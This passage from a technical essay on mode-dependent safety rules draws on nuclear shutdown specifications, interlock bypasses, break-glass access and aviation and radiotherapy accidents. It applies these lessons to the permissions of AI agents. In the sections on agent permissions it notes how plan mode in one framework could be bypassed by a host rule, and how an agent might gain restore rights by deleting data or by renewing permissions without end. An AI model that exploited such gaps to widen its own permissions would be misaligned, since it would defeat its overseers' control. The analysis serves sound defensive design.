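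*Risk-Informed Evaluation of Changes to Technical Specification Required Action Endstates* (Haessler, Andrachek and Andre, 2010) compares Modes 4 and 5 for Westinghouse plants. After the chain reaction stops, the fuel still gives off decay heat, which the plant must remove. In Mode 4, operators can use a steam-driven feedwater pump, which works without AC power. Losing outside power is more dangerous in Mode 5, because operators then depend on a shutdown cooling system that needs AC power. Moving between the two modes also adds risk, because operators have to realign the cooling system, and an error could interrupt cooling or drain water from the reactor.

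For many faults, the study therefore recommended stopping in Mode 4, making the repair there and returning to power, and its risk calculations supported this. Westinghouse and its customers also had a commercial interest in the result, since skipping Mode 5 saves about 24 hours per shutdown. The NRC accepted the change only for short repairs, usually with a single train out of service. It also noted that some automatic protection is unavailable in Mode 4, so operators would have to respond to certain accidents themselves. The industry had withdrawn its request for several other specifications, including those on containment pressure.

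The NRC had already prepared a similar change for plants built by Babcock & Wilcox, and NRC (2007) states that cold shutdown "may not represent the most risk effective course of action". NRC (2012) offered the Westinghouse version to individual plants, and the NRC later approved it for Indian Point Units 2 and 3.

The new end state let a plant that was shutting down remain in Mode 4 indefinitely with certain equipment broken. As a result, the first exception in LCO 3.0.4 would also have let a plant in Mode 5 heat up to Mode 4 with that equipment broken, which nobody had analyzed. The NRC's evaluation, which Haessler and colleagues include in their report, therefore requires a note in each affected specification to prevent this.

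In the database example, Frozen corresponds to cold shutdown. It permits the fewest actions, but switching to it halfway through a migration could leave tables that neither the old nor the new version of the application can use. It may be safer to finish the migration first or to move to Recovering and restore the previous version.

### Suspending a safeguard by hand

Operators sometimes need to suspend a rule without changing the mode, and the nuclear specifications allow this for narrow purposes. For example, operators may return a broken component to service solely to test whether it works again, but not to do other maintenance.

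In chemical plants and refineries, the corresponding practice is a bypass, a deliberate and usually temporary suspension of an interlock. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, sets conditions for running the process during a bypass. The company must analyze the hazards and provide compensating measures that reduce the risk enough, such as an operator who watches the pressure and can stop the pump. It must also set how long the bypass may last and make sure operators can see that it is active.

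These conditions matter most during start-up, when operators are already stretched. According to Control Engineering, plants often justify a bypass at that stage by arguing that start-ups are rare and short. According to the same article, operators are also likely to bypass safeguards that don't suit the way they actually run the plant.

An explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, shows how this can happen. On August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel burst and killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2011 report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction and Pressure Vessel Explosion*, describes the causes. The vessel, called a residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators were restarting the unit after a long outage, during which the company had replaced the vessel and upgraded the control system.

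The written procedure required the operators to fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to a minimum temperature before adding any methomyl. At that temperature methomyl breaks down as it arrives, so it can't accumulate. Interlocks should have kept the feed closed until then, but the operators bypassed them. Methomyl built up in the vessel, and when it began to decompose, the reaction ran out of control.

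The interlocks tested the right condition, but the operators could suspend the rule, so a correct mode signal would not have helped. The vessel's heater was known to perform poorly, and operators had come to bypass the interlocks to get the unit started. A time limit alone would not have fixed that, since they would have needed a new bypass at the next start-up. Repeated bypasses of the same interlock indicate that the equipment or the rule needs to change.

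### Break-glass access

Computer systems have a similar mechanism called break-glass access, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. It lets someone obtain an emergency permission immediately, without the usual approval. The system alerts others, records what the person does, and withdraws the permission afterwards. Someone then reviews whether the emergency was real.

Hospitals are a common example. A doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient whom another department normally treats, and the patient could die while the doctor waits for an administrator to grant access. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires health care organizations to have a procedure for reaching necessary electronic records in an emergency.

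Break-glass access lets a user act without prior approval and holds them accountable afterwards. This works best when the possible harm is limited and the user can be punished for misuse. A doctor who opens a celebrity's file out of curiosity, for example, risks being fired. An AI agent faces no comparable penalty, and reviewing its actions the next morning cannot bring back data it has destroyed. Break-glass access is therefore easier to justify for an agent that needs to read logs or take a fresh backup than for one that needs to restore an old backup.

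The emergency route must also keep working when parts of the system fail. If the approval service depends on the database that has just failed, nobody can authorize the restore. A separate credential for a human engineer solves this, provided the agent cannot read it.

### Who changes an agent's permissions?

Two systems for controlling AI agents give the agent no authority over its own permissions. One is *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an access control framework that treats the agent as untrusted. Users create and remove permissions on a dashboard, and the agent cannot change them unless the user allows it. In a company, a supervisor or the legal department could grant permissions instead. The framework enforces whatever they grant, so it cannot correct a grant that is too broad.

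Agentao, the research system in which the model only proposes actions, lets the user or the host application choose the permission mode. Its order of checks matters as much as who sets the mode. According to the procedure that Jin and colleagues publish, the system handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It denies actions on a fixed list of unsafe operations, whatever the mode.
2. In read-only mode, it denies everything that is not read-only.
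3. It applies any prohibitions set for the current run.
4. It applies the host's own rules, and the first match decides.
5. It applies the rules for the permission mode, and again the first match decides.
6. If no rule has matched, it asks for confirmation where the tool requires it and otherwise allows the action.

Read-only mode is robust because its check comes before any rule that could allow a change. Plan mode, which is also supposed to prevent file edits, appears to be weaker. If the host has a general rule that allows file edits, that rule matches at step 4, and the system never reaches the plan-mode rule at step 5. Switching to plan mode would then not prevent those edits. Agentao's plugins are safer. Before a tool runs, they can deny an action, require confirmation or add restrictions, but the paper describes no way for them to turn a denial into a permission.

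The same questions arise for the mode of the controlled system. One possible set of answers for the database is:

| Mode change | Who may request it | Who must approve it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to Frozen | Owner or agent | Nobody | When the owner lifts the freeze |
| Frozen to Normal | Owner | Owner | At the next mode change |
| Migrating to Frozen | Owner or agent | Engineer on duty | When the owner lifts the freeze |
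| Normal to Recovering | Engineer or agent | Engineer on duty | When the data pass an integrity check |
| Frozen to Recovering | Engineer or agent | Owner | When the data pass an integrity check |

An agent may freeze a database in Normal mode without approval, because the freeze only removes permissions. A mistaken freeze still interrupts customers' writes, so the owner might limit how often the agent can freeze the database. Freezing it during a migration needs approval because that can leave tables half-changed. Entering Recovering mode needs approval because it permits a restore, and the engineer should check independently that data are missing and find out why. This check also prevents an agent from gaining permission to restore records by deleting them.

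Nuclear plants can let an operator declare equipment broken without a second opinion, because the declaration only starts a time limit and adds duties. An agent's report that data are missing, however, can lead to new permissions. The agent should be free to make the report, but the report alone should not change the mode.

Approval to restore should also expire after a fixed time, as a start-up bypass does. When the time runs out, only the permission to restore should end, and the engineer must then decide whether to renew it. The database should not return to Normal, because its data are still damaged. AC4A has no obvious place for such a time limit, because its permissions consist only of a resource and an action. For example, a permission to write to the 2026 calendar determines which events the agent may change, not when the permission ends.

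Renewals need a limit, because an agent that renews a one-hour restore permission every hour has a permanent permission in practice. Similarly, a plant with alternating faults can meet every deadline without ever completing its repairs. The policy checker should count the total time since the database last left Normal and require approval from someone more senior once that time passes a set limit.

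## What happens when a state condition is wrong?

Limiting who may change the mode does not help when a machine works out the wrong mode from its own measurements. A state condition usually tests something easier to measure than the fact that matters, such as the load on an aircraft's wheels instead of whether the aircraft has landed. In three aviation cases and one medical case, the test result did not match the fact.

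### Warsaw, 1993: spoilers and reversers locked after touchdown

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides its wheel brakes, an airliner has two main devices for slowing down on the runway. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forward. Either device can be disastrous in flight, so the A320's computers allowed them only under these conditions:

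- **Spoilers:** the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears were compressed, or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- **Reversers:** both struts were compressed.

Each strut needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms to compress. The aircraft weighed about 58,900 kilograms, so the two struts together had to carry more than a fifth of its weight before the reversers could open.

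Air traffic control had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal to have speed in reserve, and a strong tailwind added to their speed over the ground. They also banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched down first. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, which reproduces parts of the Polish investigators' 1994 report, gives the distances of the two touchdowns as 770 and 1,525 meters from the start of the runway. The flight data fill in the rest:

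| Seconds after first touchdown | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right strut compresses |
| 4 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | Pilot selects full reverse |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left strut compresses and the locks release |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |

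The aircraft hit an embankment 90 meters past the end of the runway and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The wheel-speed condition had not released the spoilers any sooner, probably because the left wheels carried almost no weight and the runway was covered in water, and the crew could not override the locks.

Without the nine-second delay, the aircraft might just have stopped on the runway. It slowed by about 1.9 meters per second every second between the second touchdown and the end of the runway. Had it slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, it would have needed about 1,990 of the 2,030 meters it had left. This is a rough estimate, because braking works less well while the wings still carry most of the weight. The investigators put the crew's decisions first, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing, and named the locks as a contributing factor. According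 to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the light first contact also gave the crew the false impression that both gears were on the runway.

### Amsterdam, 2009: a landing mode in mid-air

On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on autopilot. Its autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to hold a chosen speed, has a mode for the last moments of a landing called "retard flare". This mode moves the thrust levers to idle and keeps them there. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) lists the conditions for entering it:

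- The radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground, reads less than 27 feet.
- The wing flaps are extended by more than 12.5 degrees.
- The autothrottle is controlling speed.
- The aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor climbing or descending to one.

An aircraft can meet the last three conditions several miles from the runway. Only the radio height separates an approach from a landing.

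The 737 has two radio altimeters, and the autothrottle used the left one unless it flagged its reading as faulty. On this flight the left altimeter read −8 feet and raised no flag. When the crew began their final descent from 2,000 feet, the remaining conditions became true and the thrust went to idle. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which was correct, so it kept following the normal path to the runway. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on that path.

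Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the normal path, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time. Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* for the Dutch Safety Board found that the crew therefore expected idle thrust for about 70 seconds. At 750 feet the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots, and at 460 feet the stall warning went off. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

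In 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two flights on which negative height readings triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that pilots had enough warning to intervene. The Dutch Safety Board disagreed and thought Boeing should have told airlines and pilots about the problem.

### Yakima, 1987: a skipped check on a radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993. The last accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, involved the check on the turntable's position.

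The turntable placed different equipment in the path of the beam. For X-ray treatment, it held a metal target that turned a powerful electron beam into X-rays and a filter that spread them evenly. In a third position, it held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would fall. Nothing in that position could weaken the beam, so the program was supposed to block the beam until the turntable was in the right place. It worked as follows:

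1. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other parts of the machine.
2. Each run added 1 to a variable called Class3. Any value other than zero meant that the program still had to check the turntable.
3. A second routine read Class3. It checked the turntable if the value was not zero and skipped the check if it was.
4. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. On every 256th run, it went back to zero.
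5. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

In Yakima, the operator turned the turntable to the lamp position to check where the patient was lying, then pressed "set" at the wrong moment. The beam came on at full strength with no target or filter in its path. The patient should have received a total of 86 rads but received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000, and died that April.

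The program never used the position sensors' readings, so the sensors were not at fault. The manufacturer corrected the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every run. The error was dangerous because zero meant "nothing to check". On the certified mode selector for industrial machines, zeros on all outputs permit nothing, so the same kind of overflow would have stopped the machine. The older Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that did not depend on the program, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this protection.

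### Copenhagen, 2022: a bounce while a reverser was closing

On April 8, 2022, an A320 flown by the Portuguese airline TAP touched down in Copenhagen in gusty wind. The commander selected full reverse thrust, then disliked the aircraft's attitude and pushed the thrust levers forward to take off again. The right engine's reverser closed and that engine went to full thrust, but the left engine's reverser stayed open.

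The Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024) explains the logic. Each engine has its own computer, which opens the reverser when both main struts are compressed and the thrust lever is in the reverse range. Closing it also requires both struts to be compressed. What happens next depends on when the pilot moves the lever out of the reverse range:

- If the computer has a ground signal at that moment, it keeps the closing command active for eight seconds or until all four reverser doors are shut, even if the aircraft leaves the ground.
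- If it has no ground signal at that moment, it starts closing the doors when the signal arrives but stops as soon as the signal disappears.

The aircraft bounced just as the commander moved the levers, and the left strut extended. The right engine's computer still had a ground signal, but the left engine's already had an air signal. Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop* attributes the difference to slightly misaligned levers and small delays in the two separate signal paths. When both struts compressed again, the aircraft was on the ground too briefly for the left reverser to close.

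The aircraft veered left and crossed the edge of the runway just above the ground. One safeguard worked when the left engine's computer held the engine at idle because the reverser was open, which kept the engine from producing strong reverse thrust. The crew climbed away, shut down the engine and landed safely. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

Danish investigators found no relevant fault in the reverser's hardware, and in tests its actuators closed within two seconds under that day's load. The flight recorder stored the lever position only once per second, too rarely to prove the exact order of events. But a test computer behaved the same way when given the same inputs, and the investigators accepted that behavior as the only likely explanation.

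A similar accident had happened in Cranbrook, Canada, in February 1978. The pilots of a Boeing 737 opened the reversers after landing, then took off again before the left reverser had closed. Canada then asked manufacturers to show that an aircraft could land, open its reversers, close them and take off again. The A320's logic could pass that test because the test did not include a bounce.

### Four kinds of error

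The errors in the four cases arose at different points between the real state and the computed mode. In the notation used earlier, μ(*s*) is the real mode of a system in state *s*. A checker takes a measurement *m*(*s*) and applies a test *g* to it, computing the mode as *g*(*m*(*s*)).

| Kind of error | Case | Fact the rule needed | What the machine used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy | Warsaw | The aircraft has landed | Load on both struts, or speed of the wheels | False denial of spoilers and reversers |
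| Failed sensor | Amsterdam | The aircraft is about to touch down | Height from the left radio altimeter | False permit for idle thrust |
| Coding error | Yakima | The turntable is in the right position | A counter that decided whether to check | False permit for the beam |
| Mode change in mid-action | Copenhagen | The reverser still has to close | A ground signal at the moment the lever moved | False denial of closing |

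A poor proxy gives the same measurement for two states that belong to different modes, even though every instrument works. For example, a database monitor might treat an empty table as a sign of data loss, although the owner may have emptied it on purpose. A failed sensor reports something other than *m*(*s*), as when a monitor loses its connection and reports zero rows. With a coding error, the program does not carry out the test *g* that its designers intended, as when a policy checker reads a missing mode as Normal.

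A mode change during an action can cause harm even if the computed mode was correct when the checker read it. If the action starts at time *t* and takes *d* seconds, the mode must permit it until *t* + *d*, but the checker has tested only the mode at *t*. For example, the schema change may still be running when the owner declares a freeze. Software agents face a related problem with stale state, when a recorded fact is out of date by the time the action takes effect.

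Accidents do not always fit a single category. The Amsterdam crash required both a faulty altimeter and a design that relied on it. In Copenhagen the computer did what its designers had specified, so one could also call the specification wrong. The categories are still useful because they call for different repairs. A better altimeter would not have helped in Warsaw, and no sensor would have corrected the counter in the Therac-25.

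### Why denial is not always safe

Denying an action when the facts are uncertain is safe only if the system can remain as it is without harm, though designers often treat denial as the safe choice in general. Denial would have been safe for the Therac-25, because a patient can wait while someone checks the turntable. It was dangerous in Warsaw, where the aircraft used up 755 meters of runway while its spoilers and reversers stayed locked.

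The locks were there to keep a reverser from opening in flight. On May 26, 1991, a thrust reverser on Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, opened while the aircraft was climbing over Thailand. The aircraft broke up, and all 223 people on board died. The crew had not commanded the reverser to open, and investigators never established exactly what caused it, so the accident is not evidence of a faulty ground condition. It does show that wrongly permitting a reverser to open in flight can destroy the aircraft.

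Regulators tightened their rules after the Lauda crash, and Airbus added an independent lock to the A320 family. According to the Danish Accident Investigation Board, a separate valve now cuts off hydraulic pressure to each reverser. It opens only if the aircraft is below 6 feet or its wheels are turning faster than 72 knots, and only if the other engine's thrust lever is not far forward. The valve stays open for 15 seconds after those conditions end so that a reverser can finish closing.

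Making a condition stricter usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a rule uses two sensors whose errors are independent. Each reports "ground" in the air with probability *p* and "air" on the ground with probability *q*.

| Rule for "on the ground" | False permit | False denial |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must report it | *p*² | 2*q* − *q*² |
| One sensor is enough | 2*p* − *p*² | *q*² |
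| Two of three sensors must report it | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ |

If *p* and *q* are both 1 in 1,000 (invented figures), requiring both sensors reduces false permits to 1 in a million but raises false denials to about 1 in 500. Accepting either sensor does the reverse. A third sensor reduces both to about 3 in a million, but only if the errors are independent. The errors were not independent in Warsaw, because the same light, banked touchdown on a wet runway affected both the load on the left strut and the speed of the left wheels.

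Opening and closing a reverser also call for different conditions. Opening one in flight can destroy the aircraft, so a strict ground condition makes sense. If a reverser is already open and the pilot is trying to take off, closing it is almost always right, but the A320's engine computers required a ground signal for both. Closing a reverser in flight may carry some risk, because it requires hydraulic pressure in a system that is normally shut off, but a short time limit can contain that risk. A database owner should likewise consider how much harm a false permit and a false denial would do for each action, instead of choosing one default for the whole mode.

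### Which remedies would have worked?

Three common remedies are adding sensors, checking whether readings are plausible, and letting the operator override the rule, but none would have worked in all four cases.

| Case | More sensors of the same kind | Plausibility check | Operator override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | No | Only if it resolved the conflict in favor of "ground" | Probably |
| Amsterdam | Only if the system compared them | Yes | Available, but it failed |
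| Yakima | No | Only outside the faulty program | No, it made the harm worse |
| Copenhagen | No | No | Perhaps, but with very little time |

**More sensors.** A second switch on the left strut in Warsaw would have given the same reading as the first, because the strut was not compressed. A different kind of measurement would have worked better. The radio altimeter read 2 feet one second before the first touchdown, so the height condition for the A320's newer hydraulic valve would already have been met. But the faulty altimeter on the Turkish aircraft would have met the same condition at 2,000 feet, which is a reason to make such a condition one of several locks rather than the only one.

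The Turkish aircraft already had a second altimeter, but the autothrottle would have used it only if the first had reported its own failure. Dekker notes that on 737s of this generation built before 2005, the autothrottle did not compare the two. A comparison would have revealed the conflict, although two readings alone cannot show which is wrong.

In Copenhagen, duplication contributed to the problem because each engine had its own signal path, and a tiny difference in timing left one engine at full thrust and the other at idle. Forcing the two computers to agree would have helped only if they had agreed on "ground". If both had registered "air", neither reverser would have closed properly and both engines might have stayed at idle.

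**Plausibility checks.** This remedy would have worked best in Amsterdam. An aircraft cannot be 8 feet below the ground while its pressure altimeter shows 2,000 feet. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the bad readings began shortly after takeoff, and a landing gear warning sounded while the aircraft was still above 8,000 feet. A program that compared the two heights would have had plenty of time to stop the autothrottle from using the left altimeter.

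A checker that detects a contradiction also needs a way to decide what to do about it. In Warsaw one strut was compressed and the other was not, as also happens briefly in many normal crosswind landings. A checker that failed closed would have detected the conflict and kept the spoilers locked. To release them, it would have needed a further rule, such as counting one compressed strut and a radio height near zero as a landing.

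In Copenhagen, a plausibility check would have found nothing wrong, because the left wheels really had left the ground. In Yakima, another check in the same program could have been skipped in the same way. A separate circuit that blocked the beam whenever the turntable was in the lamp position would have worked regardless of the counter's value.

**Operator override.** An override would probably have helped in Warsaw, because the pilot selected full reverse five seconds before the computers allowed it, and raising the spoilers would have pushed the left wheels onto the runway. But a pilot who can override the lock can also do so during a bounce, when the aircraft is several feet up. Designers have to weigh the two risks, and the Lauda crash explains why they chose not to give pilots an override.

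On the Turkish aircraft, the pilots could move the thrust levers by hand, but the autothrottle pulled the levers back as soon as they let go. To keep control, the pilots also had to disconnect the autothrottle. An override meant for emergencies should stay in force until the operator cancels it.

The Therac-25 shows the opposite danger. In Yakima, the machine paused a treatment after five or six seconds, and the operator resumed it with a single key press because the console gave him no reason to suspect an overdose. Operators can correct a wrong state condition only if they have information about the real state that the machine lacks.

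The Copenhagen crew had no override and learned about the open reverser only from an alert after takeoff. A button that could close a reverser but not open one would carry little risk, but pressing it after the alert would still have been late, because the aircraft was already drifting off the runway a few feet above the ground.

### When the remedy is a written procedure

Manufacturers sometimes leave a weak condition in place and tell operators to avoid the situation in which it fails. Airbus told A320 pilots that once they had selected reverse thrust, they had to stop the aircraft. Both pilots in Copenhagen knew this, but when the commander decided to take off again, he did not realize he had already selected reverse.

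Airbus examined 3.4 million flights by 31 operators and estimated that A320-family crews break this procedure about once a month by taking off again after selecting reverse. The reversers close normally in nearly all of these cases. Copenhagen was the first known case in which the computer did not command one to close, and the affected aircraft had made more than 95 million flights by then. The failure is rare, but crews break the procedure too often for it to be a good substitute for a correct condition.

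It happened again in Corfu in June 2024. *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by easyJet*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), describes the crew selecting takeoff thrust after the reversers had opened. According to the British investigators' report (AAIB, 2025), the commander moved the levers from full power to full reverse, back to full power and then to reverse again. The aircraft stopped about 340 meters before the end of the runway.

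After the Amsterdam crash, Boeing in effect advised pilots to trust the automation less and watch it more closely. Dekker makes a similar objection to this advice, arguing that it still allowed a single faulty altimeter to put the autothrottle into its landing mode. The Dutch Safety Board gave more weight to the crew's failure to monitor their speed, but it also asked regulators to have the autothrottle's response to bad height readings corrected.

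Airbus responded to the Copenhagen incident with clearer instructions and a software change, which it planned to release in 2025 for the most common version of the affected engine. The Danish investigators considered the software change the most effective safeguard and recommended making it mandatory. They expected pilots to keep aborting landings after selecting reverse, sometimes for good reasons, such as a vehicle on the runway.

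## Why do human operators lose track of modes, and can analysis predict it?

An operator needs to know which mode the system is in to use an override or follow a written procedure correctly. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. The pilots of the Turkish 737 had little reason to suspect that the autothrottle had already entered its landing mode. An engineer approving a database restore can make the same mistake about the database's state, and so can an AI agent. Aviation researchers have studied mode confusion since the 1980s, first by questioning and observing pilots, and later also by searching formal models of cockpit software for situations that would surprise a pilot.

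### What pilots failed to notice

An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots can also select simpler modes on a separate panel, such as holding a heading or climbing at a set rate. Short labels on the flight display, called mode annunciations, show which modes are active. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how Boeing 737-300 pilots used this system.

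A questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. With so few replies, these percentages may not represent all the airline's pilots, but the respondents also described specific incidents. In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. Most often, it stopped holding the selected vertical speed because the airspeed had left its target range, and the aircraft's rate of climb or descent could then change sharply.

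Sarter and Woods then built such difficulties into a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it individually. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. Most handled routine tasks such as changing the route without trouble, but did much worse on less familiar ones:

| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
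|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main annunciations during the takeoff run | 5 named both |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave the approach mode after it has locked on to the runway's radio beams | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. The pilots only described what they would do, so the result measures their knowledge better than their likely behavior. Two of them suggested holding the levers back by hand, which might have worked.

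During the final descent, the experimenters also switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The symbols for that signal disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. A missing symbol is a weak warning because it adds nothing new to the display that would attract attention.

The pilots had more trouble than the earlier survey answers suggested. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." According to Sarter and Woods, pilots rely on a few familiar methods and so rarely encounter the gaps in their knowledge. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they understand a system's modes.

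### Errors of omission

Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user gives a command. The typical error was a wrong command, such as typing new text while the program was set to overwrite the old. Sarter and Woods extended the idea to errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act. A flight management system can change mode by itself when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or an unsafe speed. A pilot who misses the change may do nothing when the new mode requires intervention.

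Pilots in the simulator also made the reverse mistake of expecting a change that had not happened. They entered a new target, such as an altitude, but did not activate a mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots.

The 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore involved both an automatic change and a command that had an unexpected effect. In Sarter and Woods's reconstruction, the automation began leveling the aircraft off when it came within 200 feet of its selected altitude. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. Normally, the pilot would also have had to pull a knob to start a descent at idle thrust, but while the aircraft was leveling off, selecting the new altitude was enough. The crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

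The four-mode database would also change mode automatically if it switched from Recovering to Normal as soon as its data passed an integrity check. An engineer who missed the change might still rely on deletions being blocked, although Normal permits them.

Operators can miss a mode change even when the display announces it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, although a temporary green box marked each one. Woods and Sarter (1998) found in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover. Surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator doesn't fully understand it, and the displays show little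 about what it is doing or will do next.

In their earlier report, Sarter and Woods recommended fewer and simpler modes, displays of what the system will do next, and sound or touch signals. They were more skeptical of mechanisms that block seemingly wrong commands, because these usually have to infer what the operator intends and whether the command suits the situation. A mode-dependent rule needs a correct state condition but doesn't have to infer intentions.

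### Six design features that contribute to mode confusion

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who investigated the Therac-25, and her colleagues used this research to identify six design features that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, list all six and give examples from a model of an airliner's descent. They based the model on a pilot's guide for the MD-11 but invented many details, so the examples do not describe the real aircraft. The six features are:

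- An ambiguous interface gives the same input or display different meanings in different modes. On one aircraft that Sarter and Woods describe, a single display shows either a vertical speed or a flight path angle, and 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees corresponds to only about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend four times as steeply as intended.
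- Inconsistent behavior requires different responses in similar situations. In the descent model, the message "ADD DRAG" means that the pilot must extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" requires no action, because the system adds thrust itself if the speed continues to fall.
- An indirect mode transition happens without a command from the operator. If the modeled aircraft flies too fast as it nears an altitude with a speed limit, the system interrupts the descent and levels off. It resumes the descent when the speed is three knots below the limit.
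- Missing feedback leaves the operator without the information needed to follow the system. The mode annunciation stays the same throughout that interruption. The pilot sees only a message about the speed limit on another screen.
- Limits on operator authority prevent commands that the designers consider dangerous, as the locks on the spoilers and reversers did in Warsaw. A related problem is a command that the system ignores. One crew in the Sarter and Woods survey had to stop descending and turn away during an approach, but selecting the modes for this had no effect. They eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems.
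- Unintended side effects occur when a command does more than the operator expects. At Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude also changed the mode.

These features show designers where to look for problems, but they are not always mistakes. Joshi and colleagues, who analyzed a flight guidance system, point out that indirect transitions are inevitable when people delegate tasks to automation. Side effects can also be convenient, and operators may be confused when an expected one does not occur.

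### An altitude overshoot in a NASA simulator

A list of features helps a reviewer find suspicious parts of a design, but it does not show how a pilot's actions and the software might interact over time. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposed searching for such interactions automatically. His test case was one of five altitude deviations that Everett Palmer of NASA described. It came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

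Four of the autopilot's pitch modes matter here:

- VERT SPD climbs at a selected rate.
- IAS climbs at whatever rate maintains a selected airspeed.
- ALT CAP levels the aircraft off smoothly as it nears the selected altitude.
- ALT HLD holds the current altitude.

Pilots can also arm altitude capture, a separate setting that makes the aircraft level off at the selected altitude. Without it, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely.

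The crew had leveled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to 5,000 feet. The captain selected the new altitude, which armed capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute in VERT SPD. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he switched to IAS. Three seconds later the autopilot entered ALT CAP and disarmed capture, because ALT CAP was now handling the level-off. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute.

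Turning the wheel put the autopilot back into VERT SPD, which ended the level-off. Since capture was no longer armed, nothing limited the climb. At 5,000 feet the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft leveled off at about 5,500 feet, high enough to enter airspace that might have been assigned to another aircraft. The captain's explanation was understandable but wrong, because capture had been armed and the autopilot had then disarmed it.

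### Modeling the autopilot and the pilot's belief

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: the pitch mode, which has four possible values, and whether capture is armed. The following rules change them:

1. The pilot can select VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD at any time.
2. Pressing the capture button arms capture, and pressing it again disarms it.
3. If capture is armed when the aircraft nears the selected altitude, the autopilot enters ALT CAP and disarms capture.
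4. When the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, the autopilot enters ALT HLD if it was in ALT CAP or if capture was still armed. It also disarms capture.

A third variable, `ideal_capture`, represents whether the pilot believes the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button reverses this belief. Reaching the altitude sets it to false, because the climb has ended. Nearing the altitude doesn't change it, since a pilot could reasonably regard ALT CAP as a detail of how the autopilot levels off.

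The pilot's belief and the autopilot agree when this condition, called an invariant, is true:

`ideal_capture = (capture_armed or pitch_mode = alt_cap)`

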